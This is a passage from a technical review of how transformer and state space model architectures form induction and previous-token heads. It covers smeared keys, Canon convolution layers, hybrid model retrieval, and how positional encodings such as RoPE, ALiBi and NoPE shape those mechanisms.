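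The earlier formation in the two-layer model matters for training cost too. In a simplified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. (How a network encodes position also affects how readily previous-token heads form.)

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the mixture to values. Each head learns four numbers, two for mixing the current and previous keys and two for mixing the values. The ideal induction head takes its key entirely from the previous token and its value entirely from the current one. On random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, one layer of this design learned induction much faster than a standard two-layer transformer with twice as many parameters.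 Giving the standard transformer four layers did not speed up its learning.

They also tested how well the network memorizes which token follows each of about 200 fixed pairs, a task where the previous token's key should not matter much. The new design did neither better nor worse on it, which suggests that the change favours one mechanism rather than improving the network at everything. Xu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baichuan, report better performance or faster convergence in language models of up to 19 billion parameters, trained on private data.

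### Canon layers

A short convolution applies the same idea to entire vectors. It adds up the vectors of a few neighbouring tokens with learned weights. Allen-Zhu named one version the Canon layer, after the musical form in which a melody returns at fixed delays. It computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where hₜ is the vector at token t, each w is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Allen-Zhu inserts it at up to four places in each layer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward block, and inside that block. A smeared key reaches back one token and affects only the attention scores. A Canon layer reaches back three and affects everything the layer computes.

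On the 500-token copying task, one attention layer with Canon needed a width of only 16, as did two ordinary layers. This saving is expected if Canon replaces the previous-token head. But Canon also helped on tasks where saving one layer should make little difference. In one, the prompt lists links between items in a shuffled order, and the network must name the item k links away without writing down the steps. A standard 12-layer transformer scored near zero at four links, but with Canon layers it scored above 50% at eight.

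Two results suggest that the shortcut for induction accounts for only a small part of this gain. Canon layers in the first block alone recovered a small fraction of it. In some runs, the learning curves for a single link were nearly identical with and without Canon, while those for longer chains differed greatly. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that training corrects errors more easily when neighbouring tokens have a direct connection at every depth, so the network progresses sooner from short chains to long ones. Allen-Zhu expects that the standard transformer could catch up with unlimited training. The accuracies and learning curves fit this explanation, but we can't tell from them which circuits the faster networks built.

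The gains also appear in ordinary language models. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) compared transformers with and without Canon layers, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better).

| Parameters | MMLU, standard | MMLU, Canon | WikiText perplexity, standard | WikiText perplexity, Canon | Tokens saved to reach the standard model's final MMLU score |
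|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 13.67 | 13.17 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 11.45 | 11.09 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 9.60 | 9.19 | 28% |

At 8 billion parameters, the fall in perplexity amounts to about 0.04 nats per word. Canon layers add at most 0.15% to the parameters. An early implementation made training steps about 13% slower, but a newer one slows them by 2.1% to 3.3% on a 4-billion-parameter test model. If the slowdown is the same at 8 billion parameters, the token saving would cut training time by about a quarter.

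Each pair of models shared its data, data order and random seed, and Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate of the standard model as well. The Canon version outperformed the standard one at both learning rates in every setting. But the models also differ in their use of rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The standard models apply it to all dimensions of each head, and the Canon models to only a quarter of them. Allen-Zhu reduced it because Canon layers take over part of RoPE's role in locating nearby tokens. The table therefore shows the combined effect of both changes, and the effect of the convolution alone may differ.

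Whether the effect is visible depends on the amount of training. In the 2025 study, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds, so that experiment alone gave little reason to adopt the design. According to Allen-Zhu, two far larger open models have since added short convolutions, Marin on the keys and Inkling on both keys and values.

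### How state space models recall a fact

Convolutions matter even more in models without standard attention. A state space model reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Processing long texts this way takes less compute, but the model can only use earlier tokens through what it stored in that memory.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares how such designs recall facts from a prompt. A typical prompt pairs keys with values and then repeats one key, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. The researchers trained small two-layer models of each design on prompts with 32 pairs, at five widths and many learning rates.

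To find the mechanism, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the prompt with a wrong one, which made the model answer incorrectly. They then restored the original activity at a single token, at the input to the second layer, and checked whether the correct answer returned. If it returns when they restore the value's token (the 3), the first layer must have stored information about the key at that token, as a previous-token head does. If it returns when they restore the final token, the first layer has already retrieved the answer on its own, which they call direct retrieval.

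The numbers below are the probabilities, in per cent, that the widest models gave to the correct answer.

| Design | Intact prompt | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
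| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based both use induction, but Based uses a short convolution in place of the previous-token head. It alternates these convolutions with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention and stores the past in a fixed-size memory. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena instead retrieve the answer directly, and H3 never learns the task.

Mamba also has a short convolution, which covers four tokens and comes before each memory update. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions and with none. It still learned the task with a window of two tokens, but failed with a window of one or no convolution. The network needs access to at least one previous token, and a smeared key provides access to exactly one.

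They then looked inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten networks that had learned the task to any degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key's identity forward to the token after the value. In "A 2 C 3", the vector at C then also holds A and 2. The memory stores the pair at that position, and the final token retrieves it. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, with both steps inside one layer. Restoring activity only between layers had not revealed this. A convolution can make a circuit shorter but harder to find with methods that treat each layer as a single step.

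The same paper contains a cleaner case of an architectural choice changing a mechanism. In a second task, the associated tokens come from a randomly generated grammar and can be any distance apart, so a fixed window is less useful. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, and the widest version gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. But restoring the value's token now repaired the answer, because without the convolution Mamba had learned a two-layer induction mechanism like the transformer's. Based and the transformer used induction on both tasks. The effect of removing Mamba's convolution depended on the task, so knowing the architecture is not enough to predict the mechanism. All of these networks were small and used artificial data.

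A convolution can link a key to its value, but finding that pair much later is a separate ability. Gated linear attention is a simple memory design, and Gated DeltaNet adds a rule that corrects what the memory already holds. In Allen-Zhu's larger runs without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. With Canon layers, the two were within 0.3 points, which suggests that much of the rule's benefit came from local mixing.

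Yet neither design became reliable at recall. Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for one of them. With 2,000 tokens of such text, the transformers with 8 billion parameters answered more than 97% of questions correctly, while the best model without standard attention answered 68.2%. The models without standard attention had ample memory for five facts, so Allen-Zhu attributes the gap to how slowly they learn the skill.

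### Where hybrid models do the lookup

Hybrid models combine a few attention layers with many recurrent ones, which keep a running memory like a state space model's. They are meant to keep the attention that recall needs while avoiding most of the computation and memory attention uses. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on a finding by Bick and colleagues that transformers and state space models both retrieve with two kinds of heads. In a price list with the line "scallops:50", a gather head collects the item and its price at the line break. To answer a later question about scallops, an aggregate head searches the line breaks for the right one and extracts the price. As in an induction circuit, one head first brings related information together in one place, and another head then finds it.

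Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tested twelve existing models, both hybrids and ordinary transformers, on questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a model asked where the ball is has to find Alice first and then her location. Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of this story into the same layer of a run on another story, in which Alice is in the garden. If the stream already contains the answer, the model should lean towards the office. If it contains only the name Alice, the model should look her up again and lean towards the garden.

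In Nemotron-H, Nvidia's hybrid model, the stream carried mainly the name until the last attention layer and mainly the answer after it. Four of the model's 52 layers use attention, and these accounted for 95% of the change from name to answer. Eight heads produced most of the effect at the decisive layer. The recurrent layers before it carried the name. When Kale and colleagues replaced the output of selected recurrent layers with output from a story about Bob, part of the lookup switched from Alice's location to Bob's.

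In some hybrids, the recurrent layers can also look up facts. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer matching the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which models did this. Someone monitoring only a hybrid's few attention heads would therefore see most of the retrieval in Nemotron-H, but could not rule out retrieval in later layers from the design alone.

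## Positional encoding and how a head finds the previous token

Smeared keys and short convolutions give a head direct access to the previous token. A standard transformer has to learn a previous-token head instead, which requires information about token order. Designers supply this through a positional encoding. The three best-known kinds are learned absolute positions, ALiBi and RoPE, and each suggests a different way to build the head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) found traces of this difference in the weights of seven language models. Li also trained small networks with a penalty on their usual solution, and they all learned another one, but took longer.

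### Three encodings, three ways to build the head

The three schemes are easier to compare if we merge a head's query and key matrices into one. Let xᵢ be the normalized residual stream of token i. Its query is W_Q xᵢ, the key of token j is W_K xⱼ, and their match is

qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K.

(The formulas here leave out the division by √d.) M is the head's fixed rule for which vectors match.

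With learned absolute positions, the network adds a learned vector pᵢ for position i to the token's embedding eᵢ. In the first layer, ignoring normalization, the match then has four terms:

eᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMeⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ.

The last term depends only on the two positions, so in a previous-token head it must be large when j = i − 1 and outweigh the other terms. If the position vectors were perpendicular and of length 1, the sum of pᵢpᵢ₋₁ᵀ over all i would be a suitable M, because it gives 1 for the previous position and 0 for every other. M can also be symmetric. Adding its transpose gives the next position the same score as the previous one, but the causal mask removes the next position.

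Real heads mix position with content, but the two can be approximately separated. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separates them in the first layer of GPT-2 small by writing each key as a position part plus a content part. It then approximates the attention weights as a positional pattern multiplied by a content factor, rescaled to add up to 1. For the six heads Gibson studied most closely, this approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different tokens. Some first-layer heads' positional patterns faded slowly with distance, some were concentrated on nearby tokens, and others were almost uniform.

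ALiBi, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds nothing to the embeddings. It subtracts a penalty from the score:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀMxⱼ − m(i − j),

where m is a fixed slope for each head. If m is ½ and content makes no difference, each token gets 61% of the weight of the one after it. In a long text the current token then gets 39% and the previous one 24%, so the penalty alone always favours the current token. To prefer the previous token, the head has to lower the score of the current one. It could do this with an M that gives a vector a strongly negative match with itself and no match with different vectors. The previous token would then lead with 39%. This fails if the same word occurs twice in a row, but M needs no information about position.

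RoPE, from Su and colleagues in the same year, splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates pair l of a token at position i by the angle iθₗ, where

θₗ = 10,000^(−2(l − 1)/d), for l = 1, …, d/2.

The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The query turns by iθₗ and the key by jθₗ, so the angle between them changes by (i − j)θₗ. The dot product of two points in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which gives

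sᵢⱼ = Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ).

Aₗ is the product of the lengths of the query and the key in pair l, and φₗ is the angle between them before RoPE rotates them. Both generally depend on the tokens, but if all tokens have nearly the same query and nearly the same key, Aₗ and φₗ are nearly constant, and the score depends almost entirely on the distance i − j.

The head can now choose the distance at which the score peaks. If φₗ = −θₗ for every pair, each term becomes Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j − 1)), and all the cosines reach 1 together at distance 1. Take two pairs with frequencies 1 and ½ and amplitudes of 1:

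| Distance i − j | Frequency 1 | Frequency ½ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.07 | −0.92 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 |
| 13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.80 |

With the fast pair alone, distance 7 would score almost as high as distance 1, because the pair makes nearly a full turn between them. The slower pair cancels this false peak, but another appears at distance 13, and removing it takes more frequencies.

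With ten visible tokens, these scores give the previous token only 36% of the attention. Multiplying both amplitudes by ten raises this to 99.4%. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved the general result: for any fixed text length, a single RoPE head can concentrate on the previous token as sharply as desired, provided its queries and keys are large enough. (A single head without any positional encoding cannot.)

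### How RoPE models use fast and slow frequencies

Large models seem to use roughly this construction. If we draw attention as a grid, with a row for each query and a column for each key, a head that always attends at one distance produces a diagonal line, or slash. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B for heads that gave an average of at least 10% of their attention to tokens at one fixed distance, across 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. All three models had such heads at distances below five.

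The explanation works only if queries and keys hardly vary from token to token, and Cheng and colleagues tested this on the vectors before rotation. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads had on average more than 90% of their squared magnitude along a single direction, while other heads had less. Neither the residual stream nor the weight matrices were this uniform on their own. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a component that the query and key matrices amplify. Qwen adds a fixed vector to every query and key that is large enough to dominate them.

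If content hardly matters, the pattern should persist on meaningless text. On prompts of 6,000 random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their attention at the usual distance, and many gave that distance more attention than before. Cheng and colleagues then stopped the rotation of six frequencies at a time. Attention along the slash dropped most for high frequencies, mildly for medium ones and least for low ones.

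They conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, but the random-token test supports only the narrower claim that these trained heads don't need meaningful text. Their proof goes somewhat further. It shows that, in a simplified two-layer transformer with RoPE, gradient descent produces a slash head if the embeddings share a common component and the frequencies add up to a sharp peak. These conditions are sufficient, but the same head may also form in other ways. All three language models use RoPE, so the experiments on them don't show what a different encoding would have produced.

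To find out what the remaining frequencies are for, Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key pairs at each frequency, since a frequency can contribute at most the product of these two lengths to the score. Gemma 7B has 128 frequencies per head. On average, the lowest had by far the greatest lengths at every layer, and the highest mattered mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of high frequencies; one attended to the current token and the other to the previous one. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause of the preference for low frequencies. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar preference.

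These roles fit the speeds at which the pairs rotate. The fastest pair turns 1 radian per token, so moving a word three places almost reverses the sign of its contribution, which makes it unsuitable for matching meanings at unpredictable distances. The slowest pair takes about 10,000 tokens to turn 1 radian, so over a few hundred tokens its contribution depends almost entirely on content. One head in Gemma uses both high and low frequencies. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as at the "m" of "I'm", and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues attribute the apostrophe detection to the high frequencies and the fallback to a band of low ones.

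With RoPE, a head's attention can peak at any distance, depending on the angles of its queries and keys. This contradicts the common explanation that RoPE succeeds because it makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade if every query and key is the same vector of ones, but for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance. ALiBi, by contrast, builds in a fixed decline with distance.

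Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which the slowest quarter of the frequencies did not rotate. If those frequencies carry meaning, stopping their rotation should do no harm. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, and on a second dataset it was almost unchanged (6.443 and 6.442). Stopping the fastest quarter instead gave perplexities of 4.459 and 6.468. The results agree with their account of the low frequencies, but the differences are so small that the choice of seed could explain them. The small effect of stopping the fastest quarter also suggests that models don't need the very fastest rotations, perhaps because they can build their positional heads from the next fastest.

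### Seven models and a trace in the weights

Li tested whether the encoding affects the mechanism by examining M, the merged query-key matrix, in seven published models with different encodings. A matrix that only stretches or flips vectors along certain directions has real eigenvalues, and one that turns them has complex eigenvalues. Li therefore measured rotational structure as the sum of the absolute imaginary parts of M's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. A symmetric matrix scores 0, a quarter turn scores 1, and a random query-key matrix scores about 0.61.

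Li ranked the five strongest previous-token heads in each model against all the other heads in that model. The table gives the median rank as a percentile.

| Model | Encoding | Percentile for rotational structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 89 |
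| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

All three RoPE models rank above the other four. There are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, so chance would produce this separation with probability 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest value any comparison of seven models could give. The separation also held when Li used only the strongest head, the top three or the top ten.

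Li's explanation follows from how the three positional encodings are built. With learned positions, matching a position vector with its neighbour is like matching two words, so M needs no rotation. ALiBi handles distance outside M. With RoPE, the head uses rotation to find the previous token, and this is reflected in M.

Released models differ in much more than their positional encoding, but head size and training data look unlikely to explain the split between them. GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m have heads of the same size and still separate by encoding. EleutherAI trained both GPT-Neo and Pythia on the same text, the Pile, and they fall on opposite sides of the split. The comparison is weakest for ALiBi because it includes only one ALiBi model. It also includes only one model that uses RoPE on all dimensions.

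Across all heads, Li tested whether rotational structure helps predict previous-token attention beyond what a simpler measure of asymmetry predicts. It did in every RoPE model, but also in OPT, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, which don't use RoPE. Li argues that the many heads with almost no previous-token attention distort this statistic, and that the strongest heads are the right ones to compare. That is reasonable, but Li seems to have focused on the strongest heads because of the first result, which makes the p-value less convincing than it looks.

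In the RoPE models, the strongest previous-token heads rank in a high percentile because they keep the rotational structure they started with and most heads lose it, not because training added rotation. They score about as high as a random matrix, while the typical head scores only 0.40 to 0.45.

### Removing the rotational part

Correlations in the weights don't show that a model uses the rotation. To test this, Li split each cosine in the RoPE score into two parts. Writing Δ for the distance i − j,

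A cos(θΔ + φ) = A cos φ cos θΔ − A sin φ sin θΔ.

Only the sine part can distinguish a token before the current one from a token after it, because the cosine part is the same for Δ and −Δ. In the example with two frequencies, removing the sine parts leaves a score of 1.42 at distance 0 and 1.06 at distance 1, so the head would attend mostly to the current token.

Li removed the sine part from one head at a time in the three RoPE models and measured the loss on repeated random sequences, the usual test of induction.

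| Model | Heads tested | Rank of the most affected head for previous-token attention | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 1 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each model, the largest increase in loss came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads, as Li had predicted. Llama's strongest is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed induction. Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. Other clear previous-token heads also had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads can do the same job. The experiment therefore shows that specific heads depend on rotation, but not that rotational structure generally predicts a head's importance.

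GPT-2 has no rotation to remove, so Li split M itself into a symmetric part, which treats query and key alike, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when they swap places. For general text, the symmetric part mattered 6.7 times as much. But removing the antisymmetric part from the best-known previous-token head raised the induction loss by about 50%, and removing it from one induction head raised that loss from 0.21 to 1.77. No spectral measure predicted which heads would be so sensitive.

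### The trace appears with the behaviour

If the encoding pushed a particular head towards its role from the start, the signature might be visible before the head performs that role. Li looked for the signature in 22 published snapshots each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m.

For the first half-billion tokens of training, every head looked random. The previous-token head then formed quickly, with its attention to the previous token rising from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, the share of its rotary interaction in the sine part rose from the bottom 4% of all heads to the top 10%. There are no snapshots between these steps, so one change could have come slightly before the other. Before these changes, Li could not tell from the weights which head would take on the role.

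Most of the contrast with other heads came later, as training continued for about a hundred times as long. The median head's rotational score fell from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept theirs. Li therefore calls the signature a fingerprint left by a working head. A companion paper, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), also reports that attention becomes organized in a phase after circuits form, but it is not independent confirmation because Li wrote it too.

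### Blocking the usual solution

Li next trained small transformers with two layers of attention, a width of 128 and no feed-forward blocks. Each training sequence followed its own random rule for which token comes next 90% of the time, so the network couldn't rely on memorization and had to learn induction. Some networks trained without constraints, while in others a penalty forced M to be symmetric or forced the sine part of the RoPE score to zero. Li trained each version with five random seeds.

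| Encoding | Constraint | Average steps until induction formed | Relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 | 1 |
| Learned absolute | Symmetric M | 1,740 | 2.9 |
| RoPE | None | 940 | 1 |
| RoPE | Symmetric M | about 1,560 | 1.7 |
| RoPE | No sine part | about 1,300 | 1.4 |

Every network eventually reached the lowest loss the task allows, and every version developed strong previous-token and induction heads. The delays were large compared with the variation between seeds. In three of the four planned comparisons, all five runs in one group took longer than all five in the other.

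The RoPE networks without the sine part built a previous-token head from cosines alone, which is possible if some of the cosines have negative weights. For example, cos(Δ/2) − 0.3 cos Δ is 0.70 at distance Δ = 0, 0.72 at Δ = 1 and 0.67 at Δ = 2. It is just as high at Δ = −1, but the causal mask removes that position. The differences between distances 0, 1 and 2 are tiny, so such a head needs very large queries and keys, which may be one reason it forms later.

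Making M symmetric barely changed the solution the RoPE networks learned. M describes the match before rotation and excludes the sine part, so the heads still attended by distance, just as the unconstrained ones did. With absolute positions, a symmetric M gives position 8 attending to 7 the same score as position 7 attending to 8, and the network has to rely on the mask to tell them apart. Symmetry turned out to be the most damaging constraint for these networks, which Li had not predicted.

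That result complicates the larger claim, because the free networks with absolute positions used an antisymmetric M, yet Li describes the previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo as largely symmetric. Li points out that the large models trained on about a thousand times more data and may have reached a solution that takes longer to find. If so, a small network's default solution, the one it finds first, may differ from the one a large model ends up with, even under the same encoding.

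Li uses these experiments to separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Dependence** is what a trained circuit needs in order to keep working. Pythia-410m depends on the sine part of one head, because its induction loss more than quadruples without it.
- **Preference** is what training finds fastest. RoPE networks prefer to use the sine part, because they need 1.4 times as many steps without it.
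- **Necessity** is what no solution can do without. The sine part is not necessary, because networks trained without it perform just as well.

Ablating a mechanism in a trained model shows how much that model depends on it, but not whether a model trained without it could learn the same behaviour. In Li's experiments, ablation quadrupled the loss in large models, yet tiny models whose design excluded the mechanism still learned the behaviour, only later. The same constraint might be harder for a language model to work around. Li names larger training runs under the constraint as the direct way to prove the claim wrong.

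Helping a network reach the desired solution may delay learning less than blocking the others. Li summarizes a companion note, *Steering is cheaper than banning*, in which the networks with absolute positions were helped towards a symmetric solution and not penalized for the antisymmetric one. The circuit took 1.3 times as long to form as in the free networks, compared with 2.9 times under the penalty. Starting weights tailored to a particular solution made the circuit form sooner than usual. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, the starting weights also determined which circuit formed. These results favour making a desired mechanism easy to reach over prohibiting the alternatives, but they come from toy networks, and the direct comparison comes from a single author.

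### Which encoding makes the circuit easier to learn

Li's free networks formed the circuit sooner with absolute positions than with RoPE, and Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of eight items, each followed by its label, and had them predict the label of a ninth item. They measured in-context learning with new classes of items or swapped labels, so that the network had to rely on the examples in the sequence.

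Replacing absolute positions with RoPE lowered accuracy across the data settings tested and weakened both the previous-token head and the induction head. ALiBi did about as badly as RoPE, and combining absolute positions with RoPE gave accuracy between that of RoPE and absolute positions alone. The gap narrowed as the data became more varied. With enough classes and short sequences, all four versions could reach nearly perfect accuracy, so the encoding changed how much variety the network needed before it learned to use context.

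Runs with a stronger previous-token head tended to have higher in-context accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72. In a version of the task with two kinds of input, disabling that head lowered accuracy from 97% to 20%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that RoPE and ALiBi lack the discrete cues that absolute positions provide. This is compatible with the proof that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token as sharply as desired, because suitable weights can exist without being easy to find. But the study's standard sequences had only 17 tokens. A network can easily learn 17 position vectors when all of them appear in every sequence, and the advantage of absolute positions may shrink in contexts of many thousands of tokens.

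### Why heads are harder to read under RoPE

Under ALiBi, the same matrix M applies to every pair of tokens, and the rest of the score is a known penalty for distance. An analyst can therefore study M to learn what a head matches, then add the effect of distance. With learned absolute positions, a single M also applies to every pair, but the vectors it acts on mix position and content, so Gibson needed an approximation to separate them.

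Under RoPE, M reproduces the score only when a token attends to itself. At any other distance, the rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so the effective matrix changes with distance. The analyst has to examine all of these matrices or break the score down by frequency, as Li did. But the analyst can also use the size of the sine part to flag positional heads without running the model.

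Li's networks with a forced symmetry show that M alone can be misleading. Their M was almost perfectly symmetric, so it seemed to contain no information about which tokens came before and which came after, but the heads attended to the previous token as well as any other heads did. Attention maps can also be inconclusive because their patterns are sometimes diffuse. Huang and colleagues found this a particular problem with RoPE, so they measured each head's strength numerically instead. ALiBi would avoid the problem of changing matrices, but in their experiments it was no better than RoPE for forming the circuit.

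## Positional encoding, specialised heads and longer inputs

Besides finding the previous token, a model may have to do other tasks that depend on word order, such as judging how far apart two words are or finding a fact thousands of tokens back. Its positional encoding affects how many heads share this work. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that small networks with RoPE do nearly all of a distance task in a single head. Networks that use RoPE in some parts and no positional encoding (NoPE) in others divide the work differently, and some of them perform better on inputs longer than those in training.

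### Adding position or multiplying by it

Gu and colleagues divide positional encodings into two groups. In additive coupling, position contributes its own term to the attention score, as ALiBi's penalty does. In multiplicative coupling, which RoPE uses, distance scales the match between the tokens' contents. In simplified form, the scores are

additive: s = c + b(Δ)

multiplicative: s = c · g(Δ),

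where c is the content match and Δ is the distance between the tokens. Suppose a head has to tell distance 5 from distance 6, but only for two special words. Their content match is 4, and that of all other pairs is 0. If b falls from 1 to 0 between the two distances, the additive score changes by 1 for every pair of words. If g falls from 1 to ½, the multiplicative score changes by 2 for the special words and not at all for the others. (Absolute positions are an intermediate case, because two of the four terms in their score mix content and position.)

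To see whether this matters, Gu and colleagues trained six-layer decoders with 16 heads per layer on sequences of up to 128 tokens. In one task, the network had to classify the distance between two trigger words. In the other, it had to count the trigger words, so their order was irrelevant. They compared RoPE, absolute positions, ALiBi, NoPE, random position vectors and the relative bias from Google's T5 model, which learns one number for each range of distances. They trained each version with five random seeds.

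RoPE learned the distance task fastest and reached 92.6% on test examples, with absolute positions second. ALiBi struggled, and both the T5 bias and NoPE failed, with NoPE reaching 3.5%. On the counting task, ALiBi suffered most from its fixed preference for nearby tokens, while RoPE reached 69.4% and NoPE 77.7%.

### One head carries the distance task

Gu and colleagues then set the output of one head at a time to zero. In the RoPE network trained on distances, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. They call this the single-head deposit pattern, and it also appeared in an eight-layer network. It did not appear in the RoPE network trained on counting, so it depends on the task as well as the encoding.

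It was also absent from the NoPE network trained on distances, but that comparison means little because the network's accuracy was only 3.5%, so removing a head could barely lower it. The comparison with the T5 bias has the same problem, since that network also failed the task. Absolute positions are a fairer comparison because that network did learn. Several of its early heads mattered and others did not, so the computation was less concentrated than under RoPE.

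When Gu and colleagues gave RoPE to only some of the heads and left the rest without positional encoding, one or two RoPE heads were enough for nearly full accuracy. In another test, adding absolute positions to the input of a RoPE network spread the positional work more evenly across heads in the first layer, but it was again concentrated in a few heads in deeper layers. After the second layer, removing the added position vectors from the residual stream did no more harm than removing random vectors of the same length, so the network was no longer relying on an explicit record of position in the stream.

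They also tested multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design in which every head adds a NoPE score to a RoPE score. No single head was indispensable in this network, which reached 88.3% on distances and 97.4% on counting. Its counting score was 20 points higher than that of NoPE, which has no positional signal to interfere with counting, so something else in the design must also have helped.

Their mathematical explanation concerns early training. Under RoPE, examples with the same distance can push a head in a consistent direction, and any lead one head has over the next grows exponentially as the error signal travels back through the layers. Under ALiBi, these pushes can cancel, but the proof shows this only for a specially constructed batch of examples, not for ordinary batches.

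### Does concentration make a network easier to inspect?

An analyst who wants to know how such a network measures distance can study one head instead of 96. A designer could also restrict RoPE to two heads per layer to limit where that head can form. In the runs with partial RoPE, however, the most important head was sometimes in the second or third layer, and some networks had no dominant head in the first layer. Ablation also only locates the head, so an analyst would still have to work out what it computes.

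Gu and colleagues call the pattern a training bias rather than clean modularity. A true module for measuring distance should be reusable, so they trained RoPE networks to add up several distances. The networks were almost perfect on the training data but failed on longer sequences, which suggests that the networks had not learned a general way to combine distances. This result does not show that concentration caused the failure, since a network that spreads the work over many heads might fail too. Gu and colleagues leave the link between concentration and performance on longer sequences for future work.

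Heads also specialise on more complex tasks. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia and Sanchez Macias (2026) trained a transformer with RoPE on two multi-step reasoning tasks with the same structure. Successful learning coincided with the emergence of heads that were purely positional or purely symbolic (matching content). The number version required both kinds, while the letter version required only symbolic heads. The two kinds also differed in how well they worked on longer sequences, so a network may have two clearly separated mechanisms, only one of which keeps working as the input grows.

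### How a network without positional encoding recovers order

A network with no positional encoding (NoPE) can infer order from the causal mask, because the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Suppose the marker at the start of the text has a value of 1 and every other token has 0. A head that attends equally to all visible tokens then outputs 1/t at position t, which the feed-forward block can convert into a position. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that the first layer can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can then compute an attention score with one part for content and another for distance.

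The signal weakens quickly, changing by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) similarly notes that a value of 1/t provides weaker information than absolute positions do.

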